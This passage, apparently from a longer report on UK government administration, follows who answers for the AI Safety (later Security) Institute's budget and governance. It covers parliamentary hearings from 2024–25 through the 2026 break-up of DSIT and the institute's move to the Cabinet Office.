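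The hearing took place just under three weeks before the start of the 2024–25 financial year. The government had promised to fund the institute at that year's level until the end of the decade, so that year's budget mattered more than usual. Nobody asked Munby what it would be, although she was the obvious person to ask. Lord Lucas came closest when he asked whether DSIT had enough staff with serious scientific training. Donelan answered that the institute had attracted "top talent from across the globe" and had begun testing models before and after release. She did not say how many people it employed or what it cost.

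On 3 December 2024, with Labour now in power, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Munby about the money for the government's digital teams, which had moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. They included the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for public services and has no connection with the institute's safety testing. Munby replied that the budget would formally move with the supplementary estimates, but that "for all effective purposes, I am the accounting officer for that spend now".

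Eight weeks later, Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, gave the Public Accounts Committee a slightly different account. She said the two departments were "about to transition the accounting officer responsibilities", and that budgets would move on 1 April. Munby was probably describing how the arrangement worked in practice, and Little the formal steps. For several months after a reorganisation, it can be hard to tell which official is accountable for a sum of money. The institute's own move, in 2026, raised the same problem.

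MPs did not ask about the institute's budget in December either. Kit Malthouse pressed Kyle on the department's 8.5% increase in research funding, but Kyle said DSIT had not yet allocated it.

At these three hearings, Munby therefore confirmed none of the sums announced, budgeted or spent for the taskforce or the institute, including the £100 million. She also did not update her 2023 figure of 120 AI staff. In March 2026, after she had left, a parliamentarian asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT, listed the institute's agreements with American and Singaporean counterparts and its work coordinating an international network on AI measurement, but gave no budget or staff numbers.

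### Spending controls and recruitment

The Public Accounts Committee's hearing of 30 January 2025 was about the government's own use of AI. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Munby told MPs that the government had tightened its spending controls, under which officials from outside a department review its plans before it can commit the money. Reviewers now looked specifically for high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that help make decisions. She called this the "stick" alongside the "carrot" of guidance.

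These controls are designed for a department that wants to use AI, for instance to sort letters from benefit claimants. The institute instead tests models that other people have built. It still has to buy computing power and software, but Munby did not say whether those purchases went through the same checks.

Munby had been more encouraging about buying new technology in March 2024, when Baroness Neuberger asked about risk aversion among officials. She thought that officials who seemed timid were usually trying to follow the rules. She argued that the Procurement Act 2023 would help by making flexible methods designed for research part of normal procurement. "We should make process our friend here," she told peers. Her conflicts team for the taskforce had followed a similar idea.

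The Public Accounts Committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, pointed to around 4,000 vacancies in digital and AI jobs across government. He also quoted a government estimate that technical architects, who design large computer systems, earned 35% (about £30,000 a year) less in the public sector than in private companies. Little admitted that government pay would never be fully competitive. Munby agreed with her that money wasn't everything. She argued that recruitment works when specialists can see their work making a difference, and fails when experienced people feel unheard in teams led by policy officials.

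This was close to Hogarth's argument in 2023 that the government could compete on mission but not on compensation. A small institute that works on an unusual problem may be able to recruit that way. The vacancies suggest it is harder across government, although Munby would presumably have blamed some of them on badly run teams. Kyle had also hinted at higher salaries in December, when he told MPs that the government was willing "in certain circumstances" to pay for highly skilled digital work and asked for their support when he had to make those decisions. He gave no figures and did not say whether the institute's researchers would benefit.

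Munby said DSIT had brought in more than 100 people on secondment (on loan from another employer) through a new programme in the department's first year. She did not say how many of them worked on AI. Secondments let a department borrow people it couldn't afford to hire, but secondees keep outside ties, as the taskforce's did. The committee did not ask how DSIT handled those ties.

### Kyle's plan for an independent institute

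The institute's legal status came up in December 2024, when Allison Gardner asked Kyle what the government's planned AI Bill would contain. He said it would make the AI companies' voluntary promises from the international safety summits legally binding. It would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund and oversee but do not run from day to day. Parliament would set the institute's long-term objectives in law.

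Kyle wanted companies and the public to see that the institute would stay out of "the rough and tumble of politics". He said no minister, "including me", would be able to play games with it. He did not say who would appoint its head, how it would be funded or when the Bill would appear. Munby was sitting beside him but did not speak on the subject, so this account of the plan relies only on Kyle's evidence.

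The change would have altered her job considerably. An arm's-length body normally has its own accounting officer, usually the chief executive. The permanent secretary then only has to make sure that the body has suitable controls and a sensible budget, and step in if something goes seriously wrong. MPs would have taken questions about the institute's recruits or contracts first to its chief executive. But if ministers still appointed the chair, the department would probably have kept responsibility for a case like Hogarth's.

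Munby had described this kind of relationship in March 2024, when peers questioned her and Donelan about Donelan's public letter to UKRI, the research funder. She said a secretary of state could reasonably ask how UKRI chose the members of its advisory panels, but that there was "no role for the department in making those appointments". Kyle wanted that sort of protection for the institute. But the dispute showed the limits of that protection, because UKRI opened an investigation after receiving Donelan's letter. Baroness Brown, who chaired the Lords committee, also mentioned reports that an earlier minister had vetoed the appointment of a research council's chair.

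Ten weeks after setting out his plan, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and explained it in a letter to Onwurah ten days later. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although DSIT's 2023 plan had included biased output among the subjects of the institute's early tests. It would still cover the possibility that AI systems might themselves become dangerous.

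Kyle also wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers made them openly available. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. He did not mention money or the plan for an arm's-length body.

He could make all of these changes without asking Parliament because the institute was part of his department. There may have been good reasons for them, and nothing in the letter suggests that he interfered with a test result. But if the law had set the institute's objectives, a minister who wanted to drop a subject might have needed new legislation, depending on how broadly Parliament had worded them. The law would also have had to specify which systems the institute should test. Donelan had told peers that it tested models before and after release, whereas Kyle told Gardner that it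 should "focus entirely on predeployment safety issues" and leave released systems to regulators.

In January 2025, the government repeated its promise to give the institute a basis in law, but the institute was still a directorate that June. In July 2026, eWeek reported that ministers were considering a legal requirement for testing before release. That month, a new prime minister moved the institute to another part of government, but he kept it under ministers' direct control rather than making it an arm's-length body.

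### The end of DSIT and the institute's new home

Munby left in July 2025 and Emran Mian took over as permanent secretary, which made him the institute's accounting officer. He held the post for only a year. Andy Burnham's government disbanded DSIT in July 2026, and Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that the changes would take practical effect from 21 July where possible. Science and innovation went to the business department, and the digital teams Munby had taken over went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office became responsible for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

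The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, criticised the decision. It accepted that DSIT had struggled for influence at first and that taking on the digital teams had caused difficulties, but argued that the department had just overcome these problems when the government made it start again. The Commons committee, which had become the Science and Technology Committee, held hearings on the break-up in September. Its *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists witnesses from think tanks, scientific bodies and a group representing start-ups, but no minister or permanent secretary.

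Burnham also created a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is easy to confuse with the one Hogarth chaired. In *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a press release of 24 July 2026, the government gave it the job of directing AI strategy, spreading the use of AI in public services and encouraging economic growth. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, is a former chief scientific adviser and reports to the prime minister. Ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. The 2023 taskforce had started with similar aims. The new one works alongside the institute.

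Some people from the 2023 taskforce also work for the new AI Taskforce. Ollie Ilott, who directed the first, now leads the second, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, another 2023 recruit, is both vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and the new taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

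This closeness may help the institute's findings reach the people who decide how the government uses AI. Munby had told the Public Accounts Committee that "really clear political sponsorship" made it possible to drive change across departments. But she was talking about getting departments to adopt digital technology, and a body that looks for dangers in AI has different needs. The new arrangement puts the institute in the same office as the people promoting the technology, further from the independence Kyle had in mind.

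It is less clear which official now answers for the institute's money. The Cabinet Office assigned the institute to itself on 22 July, but the press release two days later placed it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes some of the Cabinet Office's core functions. Neither document names an accounting officer. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, heads the new office. Its political head is Louise Haigh, whom *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists as Minister for the Cabinet Office.

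If the usual rule applies, the duty passed to the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, who in July was still Cat Little. In September, *Cat Little Appointed as New Permanent Secretary* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that she would move to the business department but stay in her current post until the government had found a successor. On 30 November, the institute's directors published an open letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), on a website that still described the institute as part of DSIT.
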